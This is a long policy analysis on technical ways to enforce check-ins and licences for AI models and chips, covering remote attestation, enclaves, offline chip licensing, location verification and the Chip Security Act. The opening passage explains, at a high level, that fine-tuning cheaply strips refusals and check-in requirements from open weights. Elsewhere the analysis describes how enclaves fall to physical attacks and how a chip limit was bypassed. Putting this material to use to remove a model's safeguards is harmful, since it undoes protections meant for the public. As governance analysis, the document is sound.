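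Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge of the subject in place, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal. If the subject was filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to find suitable texts and train the model on them, which takes more data and more training steps.

Filtering has worked much less well on behaviour. Other researchers have filtered toxic and generally harmful text from training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the resulting models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesise that a filter can keep out facts in a technical field because those facts are precise and come from a small share of documents. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text.

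A check-in requirement is an added behaviour of the kind that fine-tuning removes most easily. It is meant to let a model work for people with a valid token and not for others, so the abilities have to be in the weights. A developer who filtered them out would withhold them from paying customers too. The developer can therefore only add an instruction to decline when there is no token.

Training data would not be much of an obstacle either. A check-in requirement withholds ordinary helpfulness, and examples of that are free and plentiful, whereas restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous biology takes rare and expensive texts. In this respect a check-in may be easier to remove than a safety refusal.

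A developer could get some of the benefit of both approaches by leaving a sensitive subject out of the open weights and having a server supply the missing information to approved users when they need it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for hosted models, with a database that only trusted users can reach. The check-in would protect the database, much as *Diablo III* kept part of the game on Blizzard's servers. It could not stop anyone from running the model for other purposes, and anyone with a leaked copy of the database could supply the same information.

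### What evidence would change this estimate

The estimate would be wrong if someone trained a check-in requirement into a model and outsiders could not remove it cheaply. A convincing test would use a model that people want and that keeps its abilities with the requirement in place. Independent teams would know how the requirement worked, choose their own methods of attack, and continue well beyond the training budget its designers had planned for. They would also need to repeat the attacks, because a single run can make the requirement look easier or harder to remove than it is.

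Developers would probably have the best chance of making a check-in requirement hard to train out if they built it in from the beginning. Casper and colleagues suggest that methods for resisting tampering might work better if developers applied them for longer or during the first stage of training, rather than at the end. They also think there may be a fundamental limit to how thoroughly later training can suppress something a model has already learned. A check-in that shaped all of a model's training might not act as a wrapper around its other abilities, in which case the evidence from refusals would be a poor guide to how hard it is to remove.

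The cost of removing a check-in requirement would have to rise a long way to matter. If it went from $100 to $100,000, most individuals would give up, but a company or a criminal group could still pay and then share the modified model. However firmly the requirement is trained in, people can also avoid it for free as long as another developer offers a similar model with no check-in.

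## Can a device prove that its check is still in place?

A device with suitable security hardware can prove to a remote server that it started with approved software, including an unaltered licence check. The proof is much less reliable if the device's owner is willing to attack the hardware. It is also useful only if someone can withhold something from a device that doesn't provide it. The seller of an encrypted model can withhold the decryption key, but the publisher of open weights has already given users everything they need to run the model.

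### How remote attestation works

A licence token is only as good as the program that checks it, and a user can alter that program. Remote attestation can reveal the change. It is a signed statement from a device's hardware about which software the device is running, and a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key into the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
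2. As the software starts, the hardware measures it by computing a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the code changes.
3. A server called the verifier sends the device a fresh random number.
4. The chip produces a report containing the measurement and the random number, and signs it with the private key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it just sent, and compares the measurement with a list of approved values.
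6. If everything matches, a server releases whatever the device was asking for, such as a decryption key.

As in an ordinary check-in, the random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The report also includes the processor model, the firmware version and an identifier unique to the chip, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The verifier can therefore reject a machine that lacks the latest security fixes.

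On a PC, the measurement builds up in stages. Each program measures the next one before starting it, and the security chip updates a running record:

new value = hash(old value, measurement of the next program)

The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. A program can add to the record but cannot remove an earlier entry, so an altered program cannot erase the evidence that it started.

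The verifier and the party that acts on its result can be different. *RFC 9334*, a description of attestation from the internet standards body IETF, calls the second party the relying party. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) stresses that this separates judging a device's report from deciding what to do next. For example, an independent firm could judge the report from a hospital's server, while the model's developer decides whether to give the server the key.

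*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protection for servers, points out that attestation shows what code the machine loaded, not whether the code is correct. A runtime with a bug that leaks the weights still produces a valid attestation report. The report also covers only the code that the hardware measured at the start, so that code has to check everything it loads later. ANSSI found that no cloud company let its customers verify this whole sequence for confidential virtual machines, which are complete virtual computers running inside an enclave. Verification should be easier on a customer's own server, where the model's developer can supply the whole software image.

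### Which machines have the hardware

Many consumer devices can attest to something, but few can keep a model's weights from their owner.

| Hardware | What it can show | Can it hide weights from the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Security chip in a PC | Which software the PC started with | No, because the weights sit in ordinary memory |
| App attestation on a phone | That the phone is genuine and the app unaltered | Only as well as the phone's operating system does |
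| Enclave on a server processor | Which code the enclave loaded | Yes, apart from design flaws and physical attacks |
| Enclave extended to an AI accelerator | That the accelerator is genuine and runs authentic firmware | Yes, with the same exceptions |

The usual security chip in a PC is a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. Windows 11 has officially required one since its release in 2021, so most recent Windows PCs have one, though older ones may not. On phones, Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity let an app's server check that the app is unaltered and running on a genuine device. Banks use such checks, and phones often fail them if the owner has installed a different operating system. The developer of a closed model could likewise allow its app to download the weights only on phones that pass.

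Enclaves large enough for a language model are mostly confined to servers. ANSSI notes that manufacturers have restricted these features to their server products. Intel discontinued the small enclave it offered on consumer processors, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending enclaves against physical attack. Nvidia supports confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside enclaves, on its data-centre chips and some professional cards, but not on gaming cards.

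The MacBook and the RTX 5090 desktop that run Muse Glimmer therefore have no enclave that could hold the model. A developer who required one would exclude nearly every home user, including those who don't intend to misuse the model.

### The need for something to withhold

Suppose a developer sells a closed model to a hospital and delivers the weights encrypted. The hospital's server needs a key from the developer's key server to run the model. The key server releases it only if an attestation report shows that the hospital's server has a genuine enclave and the approved runtime, with the licence check intact. If the hospital alters the runtime, the measurement in the report changes and the next key request fails. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes attestation as the point at which "the business agreement becomes enforceable".

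Now suppose the same developer publishes an open-weight model, and a user downloads it and runs it in llama.cpp. The user never needs a key, so the developer has no request to refuse. The user's PC may have a working security chip that could accurately report that the runtime has no licence check, but nobody requests the report, and a bad result would not stop the model from running.

Even if every laptop had an unbreakable enclave, the owner could still run the published weights outside it. The developer could prevent this only by locking the weights, and the model would then no longer be open-weight. A rule requiring chips to block unlicensed models would work differently, because it would restrict computing power rather than access to the weights.

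Someone other than the developer may have something to withhold, though. *RFC 9334* gives the examples of a bank that refuses to transact with a system not known to be in a good state, and a healthcare system that refuses to send patient records to such a system. A hospital could use attestation this way with an open-weight model by having its records server send data only to machines running an approved runtime, perhaps one that logs every query. This would protect the records but wouldn't restrict use of the model elsewhere, since a doctor could still run another copy at home without access to the records.

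### Closed models on customers' premises

Companies already sell closed models this way. Google offers a version of Gemini that runs on a server in the customer's own building. The customer has to buy a specific Dell configuration with eight Nvidia H200 chips and give Google its identification details. A Google technician then installs the software on site. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which Google says protect both the weights and the customer's prompts.

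This product needs a constant internet connection to Google for attestation, and if contact stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. The system therefore fails closed after a grace period of half an hour, compared with 14 days for 2K's game tokens. Google could presumably cut off a customer almost as fast as it could close an account on a hosted service. But an eight-hour internet failure would leave a hospital without the model for about seven and a half hours, even though the server, the weights and the patients' data were all in the building.

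The documentation lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025. A customer who disliked the terms could run a newer open-weight model on its own server with no connection. Google also offers the wider platform, including the hardware management and data services, in an air-gapped form for customers who cannot connect. That version cannot maintain constant contact with Google, so it has to rely on other protections.

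Nvidia has published a reference design for other developers who want to sell closed models for customers' premises. It describes most current use of AI models as a compromise, because a hosted model protects only the developer's weights and an open-weight model protects only the customer's data. An encrypted model in an enclave is supposed to protect both. The steps are close to those above, except that the key store can be on the customer's premises, in which case it and the verifier could work without the internet. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell, SpaceXAI and the voice-AI company Deepgram use Nvidia's technology to protect closed weights on customers' premises.

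Putting the key store on site makes outages less of a problem but revocation harder. The design allows for an emergency in which the developer disables key release, according to Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. That would stop the model from starting again, but a copy already running has its key and would presumably continue until it restarted. A developer who wanted a firm deadline could add a short-lived licence token to the approved runtime. Attestation would then show that the runtime still contained the code that checks the token.

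It also matters who runs the key store. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes a compromised key-release administrator from the threats that the design can withstand. If the hospital's own staff ran the key store, the developer would be relying on the hospital to enforce the rules against itself.

Microsoft sells some of its closed AI services for fully offline use. These services handle tasks such as speech recognition, translation and reading documents, and do not include general chat models. Only organisations that Microsoft regards as strategic customers or partners can buy them, and they must have a good reason to be offline, such as a remote site or a rule against sending data out. Microsoft decides on applications within 10 business days, and an approved customer pays for a calendar year in advance. The customer connects once to download a licence file, which serves as a key to some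 of the software's encrypted files. The file also contains an expiry date, according to Microsoft's set-up instructions.

These programs run on ordinary computers, so the expiry date has much the same weakness as any other check in a runtime. Microsoft seems to deal with this mainly by choosing its customers carefully. Its standard versions must stay in contact with Microsoft's cloud so that the company can bill for usage. Microsoft does not say how long they can run without a connection, only that the licence does not permit it.

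| Product or design | Contact needed while running | What the seller can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on a connected customer server | Constant, with shutdown after 30 minutes without it | Continued attestation |
| Nvidia's reference design | None if the key store is on site | The key to the weights, at the next start |
| Microsoft's standard containers | Constant contact for billing, under the licence | Authorisation to use the service |
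| Microsoft's offline containers | None until the licence expires | The next licence file |

### What happens when the customer is the adversary

Processor makers developed these server enclaves largely for cloud computing, where a customer wants to hide data from the company that runs the server. The designs allow for dishonest administrators at the cloud company but assume that nobody there will physically attack the machine. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the threat model "trusts the party that physically hosts the running hardware" in this respect.

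Running a closed model on a customer's premises reverses the roles. The developer wants to hide the weights from the customer, who hosts the machine. Because the design does not defend against the host's physical access, it does not protect the developer from a customer who turns hostile and uses that access.

The processor makers do not claim to protect against these physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a response to new research, repeats that such attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* bulletin (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Nvidia also says its design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are unintended clues such as timing.

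The research behind those responses, published in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat the latest Intel and AMD enclaves and Nvidia's GPU attestation, SecurityWeek reported. In 2026, researchers showed that a malicious host could also read protected memory and forge attestation reports on AMD servers, according to Tom's Hardware.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the October attack outside the laboratory. Makers may also fix a problem even when they consider that type of attack "out of scope". AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, for example, describes fixes from December 2025 for a different problem that required physical access. But *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for robust hardware fixes for the 2025 attacks is not realistic.

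A forged report is especially damaging because the developer may send the key to a machine that has no working enclave. Once the developer learns of a flaw, it can reject reports from the affected firmware and demand an update, but it cannot recover weights that a customer has already copied. Wang and colleagues make a similar point in arguing for locks inside the model, since an enclave cannot protect a working copy that has left it.

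ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It adds that no such enclave had been through an evaluation under Common Criteria, the main international security certification, and that researchers have regularly got round the protections over the past ten years. It still considers the protections a useful extra layer. It advises anyone who distrusts a cloud company to use another company or their own guarded hardware. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to sell only to customers it trusts, or to keep the model on its own servers.

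*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models while they are in use and reached a similar result. Fifteen relied on technology already in commercial use, but that readiness held only if the organisation running the model cooperated and its users had low or medium capability. None of the 20 was adequate against a state-level organisation running the model itself, and the ratings mostly did not cover consumer hardware.

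One response is to attest to the machine's surroundings as well as its software. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to provide assurance that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. A developer could therefore require customers to keep the server in a data centre run by a neutral company. The customer would still have its own machine, but some hospitals and ministries buy one specifically to keep it in their own building.

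Imperfect enclaves can still reduce the risk a good deal when the customers are few and known. In the earlier example of 50 customers, cutting each one's chance of a leak from 1% to 0.1% would lower the overall chance from about 40% to about 5%. A reduction that large seems plausible against a careless employee or an ordinary thief, but much less so against an intelligence service that has bought or seized the server.

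### Privacy and control over one's own computer

Objections to attestation are older than language models. When the computer industry began promoting security chips in the early 2000s, the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman called the idea "treacherous computing", because it would make a computer obey distant companies instead of its owner. He worried that services would refuse to deal with people who ran altered or unapproved software, even if their reasons were harmless.

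Defenders reply that attestation only produces a report, so the owner can still run anything and accept that some services will refuse access. This is a reasonable answer when the service is a video game or one AI model among many, but a much weaker one when it is a bank, an employer or a government office, because few people can do without those.

In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed a compromise called owner override. An owner physically at the machine could make the chip report approved software even when something else was running. Attestation would still expose an intruder who had secretly altered the machine, because the intruder could not use the override. But it would no longer let an outside company enforce rules against the owner. A check-in requirement depends on that power, so a government that wanted check-ins on home computers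 would have to require attestation without the override, which Schoen opposed.

If a device's reports all contain the same identifier, services can compare them and track the device from one service to another. Direct anonymous attestation, a method published in 2004, partly solves this privacy problem. It lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is, or show each service a different stable pseudonym. A licence server could then recognise a returning device without linking it to the owner's other accounts. To cut off a particular person, the server's operator would still need to know which customer the pseudonym belonged to.

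Hardware checks raise larger worries when governments use them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) favours research into these checks but warns that careless designs could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. It recommends limiting who may see the information and what they may do with it, and using mechanisms that confirm a particular fact, such as how much computing someone used, without exposing the underlying data. It also recommends aiming the rules at the few companies developing frontier AI, which would spare home users and small laboratories.

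The enclave that keeps the developer's weights from a hospital also makes it hard for the hospital to see what the developer's software does with patients' data. Nvidia acknowledges that the design does not protect against a malicious software image from the developer, or an application that records what users type. It suggests that the two sides agree in advance on signed software, logging rules and permitted network connections, and add an outside audit or a source code review when the stakes are high. The hospital also controls its own network and can block all other connections. But if a product needs constant contact with its maker, as Google's does, the hospital must leave at least one connection open.

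The owner also gives up some control over maintenance. Under Nvidia's design, an emergency repair that changes any measured component invalidates the old approval, and Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling* says that keys become available again only after someone has reviewed and registered the new version. A hospital that installed an urgent security fix on a Saturday could be unable to restart its model until that review was finished. It could negotiate a deadline for approvals or keep a second server on the old version, but it could not approve the repaired machine itself.

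## Could AI chips themselves require a renewed licence?

Chipmakers could build AI chips that stop working without a renewed licence, and the cryptography for this already exists. The hard part is preventing owners from bypassing the licence check. If such chips went on sale, they could make up most of the world's AI computing power within a few years, because that total is growing so fast. They would do much less to control models that run on a laptop or a gaming card, since millions of people already own suitable machines.

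The appeal is that users can't avoid a check in the chip by switching runtimes or retraining the model.

### How a chip could run on a licence

O'Gara and colleagues call this idea offline licensing: a high-performance chip would work only while it held a valid cryptographic licence. "Offline" refers to how the licence can arrive, since a signed message of perhaps a few hundred bytes needs no network and could even be a printed code. One cycle might go like this:

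1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and the public key of the licensing authority.
2. The chip meters its use and keeps the remaining allowance in memory that the owner cannot edit.
3. Before the allowance runs out, the owner sends the authority the chip's identity and the serial number of the next licence it needs.
4. The authority decides whether to renew. If it agrees, it signs a licence for that chip, with that serial number and a new allowance.
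5. The chip verifies the signature and adds the allowance. It never accepts the same serial number twice.
6. If the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows to a crawl.

The chip can meter either time or work. A time limit is easier to understand, but it requires a clock that the owner cannot set back and that keeps running when the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues list clocks and a secure power source among the components that hardware mechanisms may need. To meter work, the chip needs only a counter that never goes backwards, and unplugging the chip does not affect the count.

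Metering operations instead of time makes revocation much slower for light users, though. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an allowance for 90 days at full speed would be nearly 8 × 10²¹ operations. A company training a model would use that up in about three months. Running Muse Glimmer at the speed it reaches on an RTX 5090 takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations a second, at two per parameter per token, so the same allowance would last about 18 years. An authority that wanted to cut off people who only run models would have to meter time or issue much smaller allowances.

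In its simple form, the licence also covers the whole chip, so the authority can stop a hospital's server entirely but can't withdraw one dangerous model and leave the others running. Withdrawing a single model would require the chip to detect which model it was running.

### What the main proposals would build

Petrie and colleagues propose the most detailed design, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, so it could apply rules about particular jobs as well as require the regular updates described earlier.

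If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside. It could also be designed to ruin the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues want to keep this self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The design leaves open whether the rules are set by the chip's owner, a government, or several governments that have to agree. The last option is meant for a treaty between rivals, none of which would buy chips that another could switch off on its own. For the same reason, the design would be fully open source, so that every party could inspect it.

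*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" for the narrower goal of letting the world halt the training of dangerously powerful models. Offline licensing is one of several hardware measures in the plan, along with fixed caps on computing and limits on how chips connect to one another. Chip registries, buyer checks and export controls would support these measures.

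| | FlexHEG | Offline licensing, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it | Compute Pause Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip meters | Time since the last update and, if the rules require it, the size or type of a job | Use under a licence, with counters, meters and clocks as possible components | Mainly the computing that goes into a training run |
| Who grants permission | Anyone from the owner to a group of states | Governments, possibly with AI developers | Authorities under an international agreement |
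| Protection against tampering | A sealed enclosure meant to resist states | Protection against skilled attackers, possibly including states | Caps assumed to be tamper-proof |
| Readiness | Some version is feasible, but early ones may be less secure | Several research questions remain open | Some hardware measures are not ready to deploy |

The last row gives the designers' own assessments of their proposals, and none of them presents a finished product, but some of the parts exist. Chips have been verifying signatures for years, and recent Nvidia data-centre chips can prove their identity to a remote server. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence, although the licence needs activating only once and the processor works without it.

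The sealed enclosure is the least certain part. Current enclaves do not protect against an owner who physically attacks the machine, which is the threat a licensed chip would face. Attackers would also have more reason to target the chip than a locked model, because a method that worked on one chip might work on every chip of that type. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant can be built, but they accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

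The signing key is another weak point. Anyone who stole it could license every chip that trusted it, and if the authority lost it, each chip would stop as its licence expired. Splitting the key among several governments makes theft harder, but also makes it easier for each of them to stop the chips by refusing to sign. If licences had to be renewed every three months, a dispute that blocked signing for that long would stop every chip.

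Renewal periods also have to suit the size of the cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues say regulators often cite 10²⁵ operations as a threshold for closer scrutiny. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its top speed would pass that threshold in about three days. A three-month licence would expire far too late to stop such a training run partway through, unless the chips also counted operations.

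### Location checks report where a chip is

Congress is much closer to requiring location verification than renewed licences. Location verification lets the authorities know roughly where a chip is, and is meant to catch people who smuggle American AI chips into China. The chip does not need permission to run, and it keeps working even in the wrong country.

The usual method relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) describes how a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a signed proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than about 300 km per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

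greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be in China, or in Malaysia on a slow network. Satellite navigation wouldn't show which, because its signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

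The costs look modest next to the price of the chips. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

A chip that needs a licence eventually stops working if it stops communicating. Without a licence requirement, a smuggled chip keeps working after it stops replying, but the authorities learn that something may be wrong and can send an inspector to its last known address.

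Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could refuse to run unless it had verified that it was near a trusted server. O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating chips found in countries under export controls. Either measure would turn a location check into a check-in requirement, which is a large part of what the chip industry says it fears.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require location checks or something similar for exported advanced AI chips. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

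*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main duty from that version. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment.

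Periodic visits to the customer's site or location checks by message would count as a mechanism, so it need not be inside the chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. It estimates that the government would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. This would be a very small programme for policing a global market, and renewing licences for millions of chips would need a far larger organisation.

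*The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill, also quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places. Offline licensing stops a chip from working unless its licence is renewed, so the bill could not be the basis for requiring it.

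The quoted words prevent the government from using this Act to require a kill switch. A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law, so CAIS Action Fund overstates the bill's effect when it says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

Critics object to a different passage, section 4(b) of the Senate bill, which would have the Departments of Commerce and Defense study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that chipmakers would in effect be installing a kill switch. That is an overstatement, since the section only requires a study, but the worry is understandable because the government might later want to use the results.

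The Act could also reward chipmakers. The text filed with the House Rules Committee in June 2026 calls for recommendations on relaxing export controls for chips that have these mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar case for hardware mechanisms in general, arguing that a government that can tell where chips have gone has less reason to ban sales to whole countries.

The bill now has a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July it was one of three chip measures in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, according to *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The others would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported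 that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures on 3 December.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that congressional leaders were expected to release the defence bill within days. Until they do, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure that the clause on kill switches is still in it. Both chambers still have to pass the final text, and the president has to sign it.

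Even then, the Act would not affect most locally run models. Its main requirement covers chips that leave the United States, so it would not apply to a card that an American buys and uses at home. Export rules cover some of the most powerful gaming cards, which is why Nvidia made a weaker RTX 5090 for the Chinese market. But a location check on an exported gaming card would show only where the card was, and would not stop it from running a model.

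### Would tracking work, and what does the industry say?

The most thorough public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged each tracking method by its accuracy and security, whether others can verify its results, and whether regulators can repeat it. Message-based location checks did best, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Inspections alone would become too expensive as the number of chips grew.

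The authors expect such a system to produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price that is "feasible but non-trivial". But they also find significant shortcomings, which they think policymakers have given too little attention. They recommend that the government let companies try different methods before it settles on one. They also recommend that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after resale, and that an independent organisation run the servers. A licensing system would need similar records, since an authority can't sensibly renew a chip's licence without knowing who has the chip.

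The chip industry has opposed the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes a March letter in which the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia staff had privately said they could track the chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Transformer also mentions a successful demonstration on H100 chips, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to accept for the basic method.

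The industry's other objections are stronger. Foreign customers may avoid chips that report to the American government and buy from a Chinese supplier such as Huawei, though its chips are still behind. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that attackers could exploit a flaw in the mechanism, and that American hospitals, armed forces and power companies use the same chips. This security objection is much stronger against licensing than against location checks, because a flaw in a licence check might let an attacker turn a chip off rather than just find out where it is.

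Nvidia has its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had developed and deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At the hearing he accepted that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

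Nvidia said in December 2025 that customers could choose whether to install its fleet-monitoring software, and that the software could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. Software like that can help an honest company find a missing server, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. Huang's testimony did not mention any ability to switch off a chip, and Nvidia has repeatedly said that its chips have no kill switches.

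### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to stop customers from using its chips for a particular purpose. In early 2021 people were buying gaming cards in bulk to mine the cryptocurrency Ether, and gamers struggled to find them in shops. That February Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limit that roughly halved its speed at mining Ether. The limit relied on the chip, its firmware and Nvidia's driver software checking one another. In May Nvidia extended it to new versions of several other cards.

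Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining speed did not hold for long. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally published a test version of its driver that removed the limit from many RTX 3060s. Miners had recovered about 70% of full speed on the later cards by August, and practically all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining altogether that September, and Nvidia dropped the limit soon afterwards.

This precedent is discouraging, but it applies only in part. Nvidia's cards were cheap and had no sealed enclosure, and the company wanted to discourage miners rather than guard against a national danger. The limit also had to detect and restrict one type of calculation without affecting games. A licence for the whole chip avoids that problem because all calculations stop when it expires. A licence for a particular AI model would make the problem worse, because the chip would have to distinguish that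 model from other language models, which all do much the same arithmetic.

The accidental driver release is perhaps the most useful example for anyone designing a licence. Nvidia controlled every part of the system, yet it undid its own restriction within weeks, without any attack. Cards sold before the limit also kept mining at full speed, and a licence requirement would likewise not cover chips sold before it began.

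### How fast licensed chips would replace the old ones

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, older chips soon make up a small share of total computing power.

If sales of computing power grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, and the last year before a mandate counts as 1 unit, then the year before that contributed 1/2.5, or 0.4 units, the year before that 0.16, and so on, for a total of about 1.67 units. In the first year of the mandate, companies sell another 2.5 units, all licensed. If no chips are retired, the unlicensed share is then 1.67 out of 4.17, or 40%. It falls by the same factor every year, so after *t* years it is 1/2.5^*t*.

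The result depends heavily on continued growth. The table shows the unlicensed share if growth stays at 2.5-fold and if it slows when the mandate starts.

| Yearly growth in sales after the mandate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2-fold | 45% | 22% | 11% |
| 1.5-fold | 53% | 31% | 19% |
| None | 63% | 45% | 36% |

Old chips break down or become too expensive to run, which would lower these figures, but chips from countries outside the agreement would raise them. If 10% of new computing power came from makers who ignored the mandate, the unlicensed share after three years would be about 16% instead of 6%, and it could never fall below 10%. China is trying to expand chip production quickly, so the gap could be serious unless it joined the agreement.

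The count also wouldn't start until the first licensed chip went on sale, and Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock of unlicensed computing power would by then be 6 to 16 times as large as today's. O'Gara and colleagues cite this sort of delay as a reason to start research now, before governments know whether they will want the result.

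These numbers are encouraging for the largest training runs. Anyone training a frontier model without a licence would have to gather tens of thousands of ageing chips from a shrinking part of the market and house them in a building with the power supply of a small town, which an authority might well notice. Three or four years after a mandate, the attempt would also be far behind what licensed companies could do.

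### Why this helps little with small models

Someone who wants to run a model at home needs only one suitable machine, however small its share of the world's computing power. The RTX 5090 that runs Muse Glimmer today will still run it after three years of licensed sales, when unlicensed chips have fallen to 6% of the total. Their share falls because licensed chips add to the total, while the number of old chips stays the same apart from breakages.

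Old chips also become more useful over time, because developers keep making models of a given size more capable. A card bought in 2025 could not run anything as good as Muse Glimmer at the time, because no such model existed yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise this problem for training and propose that experts regularly lower the threshold at which the rules apply. A lower threshold would change what licensed chips may do, but would not affect a chip made without a meter.

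The proposals aren't designed for home computers. O'Gara and colleagues, who would aim the rules at frontier developers, cite an estimate that, as of 2023, high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips made, or fewer than 1 in 400,000. Licensing only those chips would probably not disrupt ordinary computing, but it would also leave ordinary computers unlicensed. Petrie and colleagues similarly list a limit on cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale use, along with a set of workloads that nobody could later forbid. A chip under rules like these would probably run a 30-billion-parameter model without anyone's permission.

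Thresholds meant for training would not catch this use either. Running on an RTX 5090, Muse Glimmer would have to generate text continuously for about 20,000 years to reach 10²⁵ operations.

A government could extend the requirement to gaming cards, laptops and phones. It would then have to renew licences for hundreds of millions of devices, most of whose owners never run a dangerous model. Each device would need a sealed enclosure or something nearly as strong. If the government licensed only data-centre chips, some buyers would turn to consumer ones. O'Gara and colleagues note that customers have already bought gaming cards in large numbers and linked them together to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms.

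Licensing is more useful for controlling the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs roughly a full server of recent data-centre chips, and its successors may need even newer ones. A few years into a mandate, many of the machines able to run such a model at a useful speed would need licences. An authority could make renewal depend on a promise not to run certain models and enforce the promise with audits, much as the Chip Security Act would allow audits to enforce export rules. Owners of servers bought before the mandate could keep using them without a licence, and those servers would probably sell for more second-hand.

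## Whom would a check-in rule bind, and what would it cost them?

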